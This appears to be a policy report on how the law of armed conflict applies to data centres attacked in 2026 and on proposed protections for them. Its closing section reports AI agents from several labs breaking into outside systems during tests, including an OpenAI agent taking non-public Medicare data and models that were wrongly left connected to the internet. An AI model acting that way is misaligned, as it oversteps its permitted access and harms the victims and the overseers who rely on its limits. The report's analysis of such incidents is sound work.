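Lawyers call a defender's duties to protect civilians passive precautions. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires three, each "to the maximum extent feasible". States must try to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives. They must avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. They must take other precautions needed to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations, which can include shelters, firefighting and backups of important data.

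The Emirates, Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia have all joined the Protocol. A similar customary rule binds states that have not joined, and Just Security notes that the US Law of War Manual contains this rule. The Tallinn Manual applies the duty to computing and calls for states to separate, compartmentalise or otherwise shield civilian data and systems.

A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, which include the success of military operations. An army therefore doesn't have to give up computing it can't fight without. It would have a much weaker justification for sharing a data center with hospitals only to save money.

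It is too late to build a second data centre a week before a war. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians once fighting starts. Zhou also wants governments to clarify in peacetime when military use would make civilian infrastructure a military objective.

Article 58 is hard to apply to rented computing. Its basic duty, as McKenzie and Massingham (2021) explain in *Taking Care Against the Computer*, is for defenders to keep military installations away from civilians. This is simple when one government controls both the installation and the land around it. But if American forces rented servers in a commercial building in Dubai, the Emirates, which would control the site, might not know that it had a military tenant. The United States wouldn't control the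 site, and since Article 58 refers to civilians "under their control", it could argue that protecting Dubai's bank customers was the Emirates' job.

Each government probably has a duty to use the control it has. The United States could choose where to run its software, and the United Arab Emirates could require providers to disclose foreign military work as a condition of operating there.

### Why the attacker still has duties

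If a defender fails to take these precautions, the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians and try to reduce it. Article 51(8) of the Protocol expressly requires this when the defender uses civilians as shields, and the ICRC's study of customary law takes the same position when the defender merely neglects its precautions. The ICRC repeated in July 2026 that the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply when a technology company's infrastructure has become a military objective.

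A defender's negligence does not cancel the attacker's duties to civilians. If it did, patients and bank customers would lose their protection because of where the army put its software, a decision they didn't make and probably never heard about. The same applies in reverse, so Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres do not excuse Ukraine from protecting the civilians who depend on the remaining ones.

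A defender that moves military work into a civilian building may turn the building into a lawful target, and a court could hold both sides responsible for different breaches. But enforcement against defenders is weak. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to use civilians as shields, but not to neglect passive precautions.

### Separating military and civilian work

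Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes sets out three ways to reduce the danger from sharing.

The safest option is for armed forces not to use data centres that serve civilians at all. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents and operational plans in a dedicated military data centre. North Korean hackers stole documents from it, and the attack did not affect civilian services. This is weaker evidence for separation than a missile strike would have given, because the theft might have done little damage to civilian customers even in a shared building.

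Complete independence from companies would be expensive for many armies, and some, like Israel's, rely on commercial chips and storage that their governments can't match. These armies can rent from a company but insist on separate premises, as the Pentagon does with Amazon's modular data centres, which are self-contained and can be used where there is little other infrastructure.

If even that isn't feasible, the army can at least avoid sharing buildings with the most important civilian services. A provider might put military software in a building with online games and keep hospital and bank systems elsewhere. This would not protect the technicians in the building, but it would remove most of the indirect danger to patients, probably at a modest cost.

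Companies say that separating military work from civilian work is harder than it sounds. *In the Line of Fire* (O'Grady 2026), a Lawfare article by lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, distinguishes between tagging military work with a digital label and sending it through separate infrastructure. When a government buys an ordinary commercial product, the company may be able to separate the government's work from other customers' only at the user's end. Tagging is cheaper, and it would let a provider identify which buildings were at risk. But tagging alone would not protect anyone from a bomb, because the military work would stay in the same place.

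Separation also exposes the army. Suppose a campus has ten equal buildings and an army uses a tenth of the computing. The provider can spread the army's work evenly or put all of it in one building:

| | Army's work spread evenly | Army's work in one building |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings that could be military objectives | 10 | 1 |
| Army's computing lost if the enemy destroys one building it uses | 10% | 100% |
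| Civilian computing lost in the same strike | 10% | None |
| Civilian computing lost if the enemy destroys all the army's computing | 100% | None |

Spreading the army's work across the campus makes the army more resilient but puts everyone else there in much greater danger. A dedicated army building is a single target that the enemy can more easily identify and lawfully attack. The army could recover much of its resilience by renting two or three such buildings in different places and leaving some machines idle in case it loses one. This costs more, but saving money is a poor reason to turn ten civilian buildings into possible targets.

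Camouflage is lawful, and the law doesn't require an army that moves away from civilians to reveal its new location. But this secrecy can endanger the civilians who remain, because an enemy that doesn't know the army has left may still suspect their building.

### Siting, backups and air defence

The duty to keep military objectives out of populated areas applies most directly to armies that rent space in city offices. Several of the Ukrainian data centres that Russia struck were in office buildings. If one of them was handling military traffic, Ukraine would have to explain why that traffic could not feasibly be handled elsewhere. Ukraine might have a good answer, since networks tend to connect to each other in cities and an army under attack has little time to rebuild them.

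The problem with purely civilian data centres is how much depends on each site. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns that much of a country's economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen very large campuses. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) calls on governments to prioritise spreading data centres out. But companies training large models have commercial reasons to put as many chips as possible on one site. Dispersal is a more realistic demand for banking and hospital services, because their computers don't need to work together so closely.

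Laws that require data to stay in the country hinder ministries and banks from keeping backups abroad. Abuwasel explains that Gulf rules on government data also apply to accountants, logistics firms and other companies that bid for government contracts, which therefore store their data alongside the government's.

Rules that require data to be stored in the country are hard to reconcile with Article 58 if the government could safely relax them. Ukraine relaxed its own just before the Russian invasion. The main objection to storing data abroad is that a foreign government might read it or cut off access to it. To reduce that risk, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of essential state records in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg that the local authorities may not enter without Estonia's permission. The agreement doesn't protect the records from a missile attack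 by a third country.

Air defence is also the host state's job, and interceptors are scarce. A government that uses them to protect a cloud region has fewer left for power stations and blocks of flats, and the duty to take "feasible" precautions doesn't settle which it should protect. An air-defence battery is also a military objective, so placing one beside a data centre in a city brings a lawful target closer to civilians. That may be justified if the enemy is already attacking the data centre. Interception is also dangerous because debris can hit buildings, as it did in Dubai when it fell on the front of an Oracle building.

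### What companies should do

Article 58 addresses the parties to a conflict, and a cloud provider is not one of them. A host state can pass the duty on to companies through licences, and an army can do so through its contracts. Otherwise, companies mostly have only recommendations to follow. In 2023 the ICRC advised them to separate military from civilian services and do "everything feasible" to reduce the risks to themselves and their civilian clients, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. They should also make sure that any voluntary measures they take don't disrupt health care or humanitarian aid. Cutting off a whole country in protest at a war could easily do that.

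Zhou adds that a company working closely with a warring party may face legal risks if its products help that party break the law. Companies often don't know what their military customers are doing, as the Microsoft and Google cases show, and these risks give them a reason to find out.

O'Grady suggests that companies tell host governments and, where possible, potential enemies which facilities are civilian and what harm an attack on them would cause. An enemy told this can't plausibly claim later that it didn't foresee the harm. But a company that can't see its customers' work can't honestly say that every building is civilian, and if it leaves a few out, it draws the enemy's attention to them.

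### When do employees lose their protection?

Employees of cloud and AI companies are civilians, so an enemy may not target them except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who are legitimate targets in modern armed conflicts*, which discusses employees of Palantir, notes that neither treaties nor customary law precisely defines direct participation.

The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for a civilian's act to count as direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected from direct attack. It must cause that harm directly, either in one step or as an integral part of a specific operation that does. It must also be intended to help one side against the other.

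A technician who replaces a failed disk in a shared data centre does not meet this test, even if the disk holds an army's files, and neither does an engineer who trains a general-purpose model. An employee who runs the software that picks targets for an imminent air strike almost certainly does, regardless of location. Engineers who work alongside an army unit and adjust its software during operations are harder to classify. Fixing a fault that could affect any customer looks like ordinary maintenance, but retuning the system to find a particular enemy unit looks much more like taking part in the attack.

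The US manual defines direct participation in hostilities more broadly than the ICRC's guidance does, including acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat. An enemy of the United States could apply this wording to American companies and claim more of their staff as lawful targets than the ICRC's guidance would allow.

An employee who takes a direct part in hostilities can be attacked while doing so. An enemy that captures the employee may also be able to prosecute them for acts that would be lawful for a soldier, because civilians don't have a soldier's immunity. ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025), written with the Geneva Academy, advises states to avoid involving civilians in armed conflict. An army can follow this advice by having uniformed personnel operate the targeting software and leaving companies to keep the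 servers running.

Companies can help protect civilians by knowing what their staff do. Guidance published by Just Security and Tech Policy Press recommends training managers in the law of armed conflict and auditing whether employees or property might lose protection from attack. O'Grady also suggests teaching employees to be careful in public statements. A salesperson who boasts online that the company is winning the war could give an enemy a bad reason to attack uninvolved colleagues.

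### What do customers know?

Abuwasel advises companies that buy cloud services to consider the "dual-use nature of co-tenants". This is sensible, but few companies can do it, because a provider's duty of confidentiality normally prevents it from telling customers who else uses the building. A large bank might be able to negotiate a promise that it won't share a building with an army, but a small firm has to accept the standard terms.

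Some customers didn't know that they depended on the Gulf. According to Abuwasel, many affected businesses had no meaningful presence in the Middle East, and their work only passed through the region. But AWS keeps its regions separate, so it is more likely that their software suppliers had chosen to run services there. A business can check for such a dependency by asking its suppliers where they keep its data.

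### Who pays for the damage?

Companies have little prospect of making an attacker pay for the damage it causes. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables to disrupt Spanish military communications. The company's Spanish concessions required it to carry official messages. In 1923, an arbitration tribunal ruled that the United States owed the company nothing. Abuwasel concludes that claims over the March 2026 strikes are highly unlikely to succeed.

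He is probably right in practice, but the precedent concerned a legitimate act of war by the United States in 1898. Iran's position is different if the Gulf data centres were civilian, because a state that breaks the law of armed conflict owes compensation. Collecting the money would be difficult, since Iran is not subject to an arrangement like the one imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In that case, a UN commission paid about $52 billion to victims, including companies, from Iraqi oil revenue under a Security Council decision.

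A provider might instead claim against the host state. O'Grady explains that many investment treaties require a state to take reasonable care to protect foreign investments. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to compensate a foreign investor for the loss of its investment in a shrimp farm during an operation against rebels, because the government had not taken reasonable precautions. Amazon would struggle to make the same case over a foreign drone attack that the host was trying to stop. The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain but not with the Emirates, and national security exceptions may limit claims during a war.

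The contract between a provider and its customers usually decides who bears the loss. Most commercial contracts contain a *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party that can't perform because of an extraordinary event such as war. Courts in Dubai read this excuse narrowly in a dispute over a charter flight cancelled when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the 2015 Yemen war. The parties had signed the contract while the war was under way, so the courts found in 2017 that disruption was foreseeable. The operator had promised a result and failed to deliver it, and it had to bear the loss.

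Abuwasel expects courts in the region to treat a strike on a data centre the same way and make providers refund their customers. That seems likely for contracts signed after 1 March 2026. It is less certain for contracts signed in quieter years, and the parties may have chosen another country's law. O'Grady adds that a provider weakens its case if it kept operating without making contingency plans as security deteriorated.

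A refund covers only a small part of the harm. Standard cloud contracts usually cap the provider's liability, often at about what the customer paid over the past year. A firm that paid $2,000 a month and lost its only customer records might recover at most $24,000, however much the records were worth.

Insurance often doesn't fill the gap, because ordinary policies for property and lost business frequently exclude war. Companies can buy separate war-risk cover, but Abuwasel warns that these policies are complex and insurers contest them heavily. *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, reported in May that the insurance market for data centres was hardening, with higher prices and stricter terms, and that insurers were adding new exclusions.

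Insurers can fairly easily apply a war exclusion to a drone strike that the Revolutionary Guard claims, but it is much harder to apply one to a cyberattack that no government admits. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that a war exclusion did not apply to NotPetya, malicious software that the United States had blamed on Russia, so the drug maker Merck could claim on its property insurance. Some insurers have since rewritten their exclusions to name state-backed cyberattacks.

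### What changed after the attacks

Amazon is replacing the capacity it lost, and Gulf customers who follow its advice to keep backups in other regions have to pay for them. Amazon's shares rose by about 3% after the strikes, and Abuwasel reports that financial analysts expected cloud companies to earn more as businesses stopped relying on a single region. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to sell backups, but small customers and public services with tight budgets may go without them.

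Backups reduce the number of people who suffer from an attack, though not the chance of one. Ukraine's most important protective step was to let state data leave the country, which it did years before the strikes on its data centres. Russian companies began looking for backup space abroad after the October strikes, but the law still requires them to store data at home.

Governments would have good reason to keep some of the most important changes secret, such as new air defences or moving military software out of a shared building. But Pure DC's public pause in Gulf investment gives host states a financial motive to show other investors that their sites are safe.

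The attacks have also prompted calls for change in countries that are not at war. Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser who founded a data-centre think tank, told Euronews in October that Europe needs to completely overhaul how it develops AI infrastructure (Kitson, 2026, *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*). Governments can do this most easily for sites that companies haven't built yet, by deciding where the data centres will stand and whether armies may rent space in them before the first customers move in.

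## What new protections could states agree on?

States could keep copies of essential data abroad, certify some data centres as purely civilian, or agree with an enemy not to attack particular sites. Copies abroad need only a friendly host, and they would have saved some of the data Amazon lost in Bahrain. Preventing a strike is harder, because the attacker has to agree to hold back. Russia and Ukraine might have found such an agreement useful in autumn 2026, but Iran had little reason to accept one in March.

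| Proposal | What it would protect | Who must consent | How others could check | Likely effect on the 2026 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data embassy | Copies of state records | The state that owns the data and the host | The owner monitors its own systems | No strike prevented, but less data lost |
| Civilian-only certificate | Buildings with no military customers | Provider and host state, though the enemy has to believe it | Audits of customers and machines | Harder for attackers to justify strikes |
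| Digital emblem | Medical and some humanitarian systems | States in general, to give it legal force | Digital signatures | None, because the attackers used drones and missiles |
| Exchanged lists | Named sites, whatever runs in them | Both enemies | Damage is visible from outside | Possibly fewer Russian and Ukrainian strikes |
| Infrastructure truce | All data centres, for a limited time | Both enemies | Damage and outages are visible from outside | Possibly a pause between Russia and Ukraine |

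### Copies abroad under diplomatic protection

Estonia keeps copies of its population register, land register and court files at a data embassy in Luxembourg, and can run some critical services from there if its servers at home fail. The two countries needed a special treaty for the site because the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations was written for buildings where diplomats work and is poorly suited to a data center. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

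The treaty binds only Luxembourg. Distance and Luxembourg's NATO membership protect the data from Russia. A host in a dangerous region offers much less protection. In 2018 Bahrain passed a law allowing foreign customers of its data centres to keep their data under their own country's law, in effect offering to host data embassies. Any government that kept its backup in Amazon's Bahrain region would have lost it in 2026.

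Bahrain's ministries would have benefited from a data embassy abroad. If any of them stored data only in Amazon's Bahrain region, a copy in Europe or Asia would have let them recover it after an interruption instead of losing it permanently.

A treaty limited to government records would not have helped the Emirati banks that could not legally move their data. They would have needed permission from their regulator to use the same arrangement, and enough computers abroad to run a bank. Keeping spare computers ready to take over costs more than storing a copy of the data, which is fairly cheap.

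### A certificate of civilian use

No scheme certifies data centres as free of military work. The nearest legal model is the 1999 protocol on cultural property. Under it, a state can ask to put a cultural site of the greatest importance on an international list if it declares that it will not use the site for military purposes or to shield military sites. A committee of 12 states decides on each request and can suspend or cancel the protection if the state breaks its promise.

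To protect a data centre, the provider would have to exclude armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors from the building, and the host state would have to promise not to requisition it in wartime. Neither step requires the enemy's agreement, so a provider and a government could start now. But a certificate of these commitments would only prevent attacks if the enemy believed it, which would probably require auditors from a country or organisation that both sides trust.

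A provider could set its systems so that military customers' work can never run on certain machines, and auditors could certify this by testing the setting and reading the logs. They would not need to see inside anyone's files. A certificate describing only what ran on the machines last week would be worthless, because software can move a workload in seconds.

This would catch a provider that secretly let the army in, but it could miss an army that rented space through a front company. A government could also order the provider to remove the barrier once a war began, so the certificate should lapse if the auditors lose access.

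Certification could also put uncertified buildings at greater risk. An attacker might treat the missing certificate as evidence of military use, although the law presumes that an ordinary data centre is civilian. States could forbid that inference in the scheme's rules, but a targeting officer in a hurry may still make it.

In March 2026, Iran said it was trying to find out what role Amazon's Gulf sites played, and certificates for those sites would have provided that information. They might not have changed Iran's decision, since it also threatened Tesla. But certificates would have made it much harder for Iran or Russia to defend their strikes afterwards, because each would have had to explain why it thought a particular certificate was false.

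### The digital emblem

The ICRC's digital emblem, the online version of the red cross and red crescent, is much further along than certification. Each system it covers would carry a digitally signed marker, but it covers only the systems of medical services and certain Red Cross and Red Crescent activities.

D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, describe two features the ICRC wants. No central body should control the emblem, so the authority responsible for a hospital could decide when and where to show it. People should also be able to check for an emblem without the server's owner noticing, because a military hacker would probably not check if doing so would expose him.

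Technical work on digital emblems has been slow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's standards, set up a working group in 2025. The group's charter requires it to finish three documents "strictly in this order": the requirements, the overall design, and a protocol for finding and validating emblems through the internet's address directory. The group planned to hold a final round of comments on the requirements in November 2025, but the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* still listed the requirements as a draft in July 2026.

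After that, the ICRC wants the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to formally recognize the emblem, and then wants states to add it to the law of armed conflict. States could do this by amending Additional Protocol I's annex on identification. A usable emblem with legal force is therefore probably years away.

An emblem could also help criminals and hostile states find hospitals. D'Cunha and Vignati answer that authorities can consider security when deciding whether to display it. Attackers also already find hospitals easily. The ICRC reported in July 2026 that many cyber operations had targeted them in recent years, all without the help of an emblem. The emblem is only useful against attackers who want to obey the law or fear the consequences of breaking it, but it gives other attackers little information they don't already have.

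The emblem works fairly well for moving workloads because a marker attached to a hospital's network address, unlike a red cross painted on a roof, can follow the hospital's systems from one machine to another.

The technical standard may prove more widely useful than the emblem itself. *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a digital emblem as a way for an asset to signal that others should protect it or treat it in a specific way under "some normative framework", which need not be the red cross. If states created a legal status for certified civilian data centres, engineers could probably use the same method to mark them.

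### Lists of sites that enemies agree not to attack

On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers power and research reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material, among other sites. Every 1 January since 1992, each government has sent the other a list of its installations with their latitude and longitude. They kept doing so after the Kargil war of 1999 and the four days of fighting in May 2025, and neither is known to have attacked a listed site.

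The agreement has no inspectors, and each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. It also doesn't require the installations to be civilian, so neither government has to prove what happens inside them.

Protecting listed sites regardless of their use would suit data centres. Suppose Russia and Ukraine had each listed ten data centres and promised to leave them alone whatever was running there. Neither would have needed to know which workloads had moved in or out. A breach would also have been easy to detect, because satellite pictures show burning buildings and outside groups such as NetBlocks can measure an outage the same day.

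An army could shelter its software in a data centre listed as protected. Keeping the list short reduces this risk only slightly. If a country has 50 large data centres and its army uses five, a list of ten could include all five. Each side would therefore need the right to reject some of the other's proposed sites. It could also have the right to remove a site later, after presenting evidence of military use and giving customers a week or two to move elsewhere. This notice would resemble the warning an attacker must give a hospital that is being misused.

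Some military use would still occur at protected sites. Each government would have to decide whether the safety of its own banks and hospitals was worth giving up a few lawful targets. It may well be worth it when both sides depend heavily on a few sites.

Giving an enemy a list of coordinates reveals little, because large data centres are hard to hide. In March, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published its own list of about 30 technology sites. India and Pakistan keep their lists confidential, which at least avoids publicising the sites to others.

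A pact to spare data centres would be weaker than the Indian and Pakistani record on nuclear sites suggests. Bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the attacker's own territory and start a nuclear war, so neither country had much reason to do it. Burning down a data centre carries neither risk. The pact would have to rely on each side's fear of losing its own sites, which some states would feel less than others.

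The case for an agreement between Russia and Ukraine to protect commercial AI infrastructure was fairly strong by October 2026. Ukraine's official reason for striking Yandex was Russia's attacks on similar targets, so an agreement in September would have removed that reason. Ukraine might have struck anyway if its real aim was to damage the Russian economy.

In the Gulf, the bargain would have been much harder to reach. The Emirates and Bahrain were not threatening Iranian data centres, so they had nothing to trade. The United States and Israel had something to offer because they had reportedly bombed data centres in Tehran on 5 March. An agreement would have needed all of these states, and Iran would have had to agree not to attack American companies' buildings while American aircraft were bombing Iran.

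### What happened to the energy truce of 2025?

Russia and Ukraine have already tried a truce limited to one kind of infrastructure. On 18 March 2025, after a call with President Trump, Vladimir Putin agreed to stop attacking energy facilities for 30 days, and Ukraine accepted the idea. The two countries never signed a common text. Each negotiated with the United States, and they disagreed about what they had accepted.

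The White House first described a truce on "energy and infrastructure", while the Kremlin wrote of "energy infrastructure". A data centre would fall under the first phrase but not the second. On 25 March the Kremlin published a list of covered facilities that included refineries, pipelines, power stations and dams. Russia counted the 30-day truce from 18 March, and Ukraine counted it from 25 March.

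Nobody was appointed to decide who had broken the truce. When a gas metering station near Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region, caught fire on 21 March, each side blamed the other. Both soon alleged dozens of violations, and in mid-April the Kremlin said the truce had expired.

The truce had some success. Zelensky acknowledged in April that Russia was hitting energy sites less often, but said it was using the missiles and drones on other civilian targets. On 13 April, while the truce was still nominally in force, Russian missiles killed about 35 people in the centre of Sumy. A truce that protects one kind of building may partly redirect attacks to others, including some with more people in them.

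A truce on data centres would be easier to monitor than one on substations and pipelines, because there are far fewer data centres. It would also need a better definition of what it covers, since the parties would have to decide whether to include only large computing sites or also the equipment of internet providers and telephone companies, which Russia also hit.

Data centres and the people who use their services both need electricity, so a clause protecting data centres would be most useful as an addition to an energy truce rather than a substitute for one.

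### The digital ceasefire handbook

The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, is writing model clauses that mediators could use for this purpose. Its *Digital Ceasefire & De-escalation Handbook* (2026), which reached working draft 1.5 in October, lists internet shutdowns and attacks on internet infrastructure among the prohibited operations.

The handbook grew partly out of an Access Now discussion at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025. Dewan (2026), in *Toward a Digital Ceasefire?*, reports the working definition discussed there, under which the parties would stop all hostilities "conducted through or against digital systems, networks, and infrastructures". That would clearly include bombing a data centre. The parties would have to consent, as with any ceasefire, and Dewan describes the model as a way to equip negotiators rather than a text to copy into a treaty.

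Participants thought that an agreement limited to cyber operations, excluding physical attacks such as drone strikes, would be easier to reach and enforce. For data centres, the opposite seems true. Dewan notes that attributing a cyberattack can take months or years, whereas a destroyed building is visible at once and the list of plausible attackers is usually short. A cyber-only agreement would also have excluded every well-documented attack on a data centre in 2026. The first of these came five months after the discussion, and the drafters now have good reason to include physical attacks.

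Mediators also have to choose whether to put the clauses in a separate agreement or in an annex to the main ceasefire. A separate agreement could specify that a digital breach does not end the wider ceasefire, but it doubles the diplomatic work. An annex is more realistic, though it gives each side another breach to complain about and perhaps a pretext for resuming the war. But The Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age* (2025) warns that leaving cyber operations out of a ceasefire can undermine it and lead to renewed escalation.

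Too few precedents exist to settle the argument. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, cites the 2020 ceasefire in Libya, which required the parties to halt "media escalation and hate speech" on websites and created a sub-committee to carry this out. The ceasefire shows that warring parties can accept a digital clause, but it gives little evidence of whether they would spare each other's servers.

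### What states agreed in late 2026

Governments have so far preferred guidance on existing law over new protections. In November, the ICRC announced practical steps for respecting the law of war (ICRC, *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war*, 2026). The steps came out of an initiative that Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa started with the ICRC in 2024.

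One of the initiative's seven workstreams produced the April draft on digital technology. Zhou writes that the workstream's discussions covered military use of civilian cloud services and data centres. Such guidance can help a government acting in good faith to plan, but it is not binding and has no inspectors, so it probably would not have changed any of the 2026 attacks.

The declaration from December's conference in Jordan had more political weight. Its 133 signatories called the human cost and destruction of current wars "intolerable", according to Reuters' *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026). Xinhua reports that they named attacks on essential infrastructure among the harms and affirmed that humans must stay in control of military AI. Its account mentions no rule on data centres.

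The initiative had 118 members in mid-August, according to Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war*, so it had gained 15 in under four months. But The Irish Times' *States call for humanity in war but are warring parties listening?* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel did not join the declaration. They are three of the five states that attacked, or reportedly attacked, data centres in 2026.

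### Will powerful states accept limits?

Their absence supports the view that strong states will refuse any limit that matters. A country with good air defences and long-range missiles may expect to gain more from attacking data centres than it loses. It can also wait until a war starts to decide whether to attack them.

Supporters of new rules can point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined and many destroyed their stocks, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But the treaty also shows how such commitments weaken when a threat is close. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

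Some protections don't need the strong states at all. No enemy can veto a data embassy, and a host government can require separate buildings for military customers on its own authority. Countries that host American cloud regions also have some bargaining power, since the companies want their land, electricity and customers. The DCO's *Civilian Digital Ecosystems at the Core* (2026) argued in May that legal protection for civilian infrastructure must extend to digital systems. (The DCO, or Digital Cooperation Organization, is an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, and Bahrain is a member.)

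The United States has more to lose than its position suggests, because many of its companies' data centres are in countries that American forces would struggle to defend. An agreement to spare listed sites would restrict American targeting, but it would also cover American-owned sites that Iran has already shown it can reach.

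## How could an incident at an AI company turn into a crisis between states?

In 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computers without permission. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as browsing websites and running programs.) The only government known to have been a victim was that of Australia, a close American ally, which responded with a rebuke and an inquiry. An enemy state could see the same intrusion as espionage or the start of an attack. Even then, it would be more likely to respond with protests, sanctions or a cyber operation than with war, unless the two sides were already close to fighting.

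### The Medicare intrusion

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal exercise. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It broke into the portal and took both public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

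Up to 54 of those 92 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and another nine passed inside the Australian government. If OpenAI had emailed someone in Australia as soon as it knew, it would have cut the delay by less than a third.

OpenAI's first account was also wrong about credentials. Its email reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but the company later acknowledged that the model had retrieved some, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The email offered a briefing, but Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website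 prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that, until a briefing that day, ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had been doing.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he assumed there were commercial reasons for the agent's interest in medicine spending, an assumption that is safer for an ally to make than for a rival.

### Companies hold the evidence

In July the American company Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent had broken in, that the company had informed the police, and that it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during a test. Until then, Hugging Face could not tell whether the intrusion was a crime or a test that had gone wrong. The two companies gave materially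 different accounts of how the agent got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had also reached the systems of another company, Modal Labs.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions by models taking part in hacking exercises against fictional targets. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test machines had been misconfigured and left connected. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

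A fourth case came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering records for an outside reviewer, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records of its models' work, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). It found no other case as serious.

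| Intrusion | When it happened | Who is known to have noticed first | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | The victim | 16 July, and on 21 July that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September |
| Three by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth by an Anthropic model | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |

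Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies. The break-ins happened in May but became public only in September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

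Before these incidents, Goldstein wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that the United States had no federal standards for reporting on AI safety and security. Csernatoni (2026) argues in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* that the companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. But the victims in Anthropic's case might never have learned of the intrusions if the company had not looked for them.

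The cause of physical damage can be just as unclear. A fault, a burglar, a saboteur or a bad software update can take a data centre offline. Amazon took nearly 36 hours to confirm publicly that drones had hit its Gulf sites.

The owner, the host and the victim may also be in different countries. An American company's agent could run on rented machines in Ireland and break into a ministry in Asia. The ministry's investigators would first trace the break-in to Ireland, where the police would have no access to the American company's records. Sometimes the victim is hit by chance. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company the model had not targeted.

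### The same intrusions between enemies

If the June agent had looked for medical spending data in Iran, investigators there would have found that software from a Pentagon supplier had tried one government agency after another, copied internal files and left a file of its own on a server. A spy might leave much the same traces. The US government could truthfully deny involvement, but Iran's government would have little reason to believe the denial.

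OpenAI might also have hesitated to send its email. Telling an enemy government about a weakness in its systems raises sanctions and national security questions, and a company would probably take those to its own government first. By then Iran could have had weeks to reach its own conclusions about the incident.

Anthropic's and Google's cases would have looked worse in one respect, because the models were taking part in hacking tests. A Chinese company that found such a model in its systems would be right to conclude that someone had told the model to attack something, though it would be mistaken about the intended target.

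Identifying the model would not show who sent it. Chinese state-sponsored hackers have used Claude, so a Claude agent in a foreign network could be working for China, the United States or a criminal, or it could have accidentally left a test environment.

China's public reaction to the American incidents has been fairly measured. In September its intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model as risks to Chinese critical infrastructure, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Two days later his ministry issued a warning about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' website, and treated the episode as a failure of AI safety (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*). The ministry might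 have reacted less calmly if the website had been Chinese.

### When does a state answer for a company?

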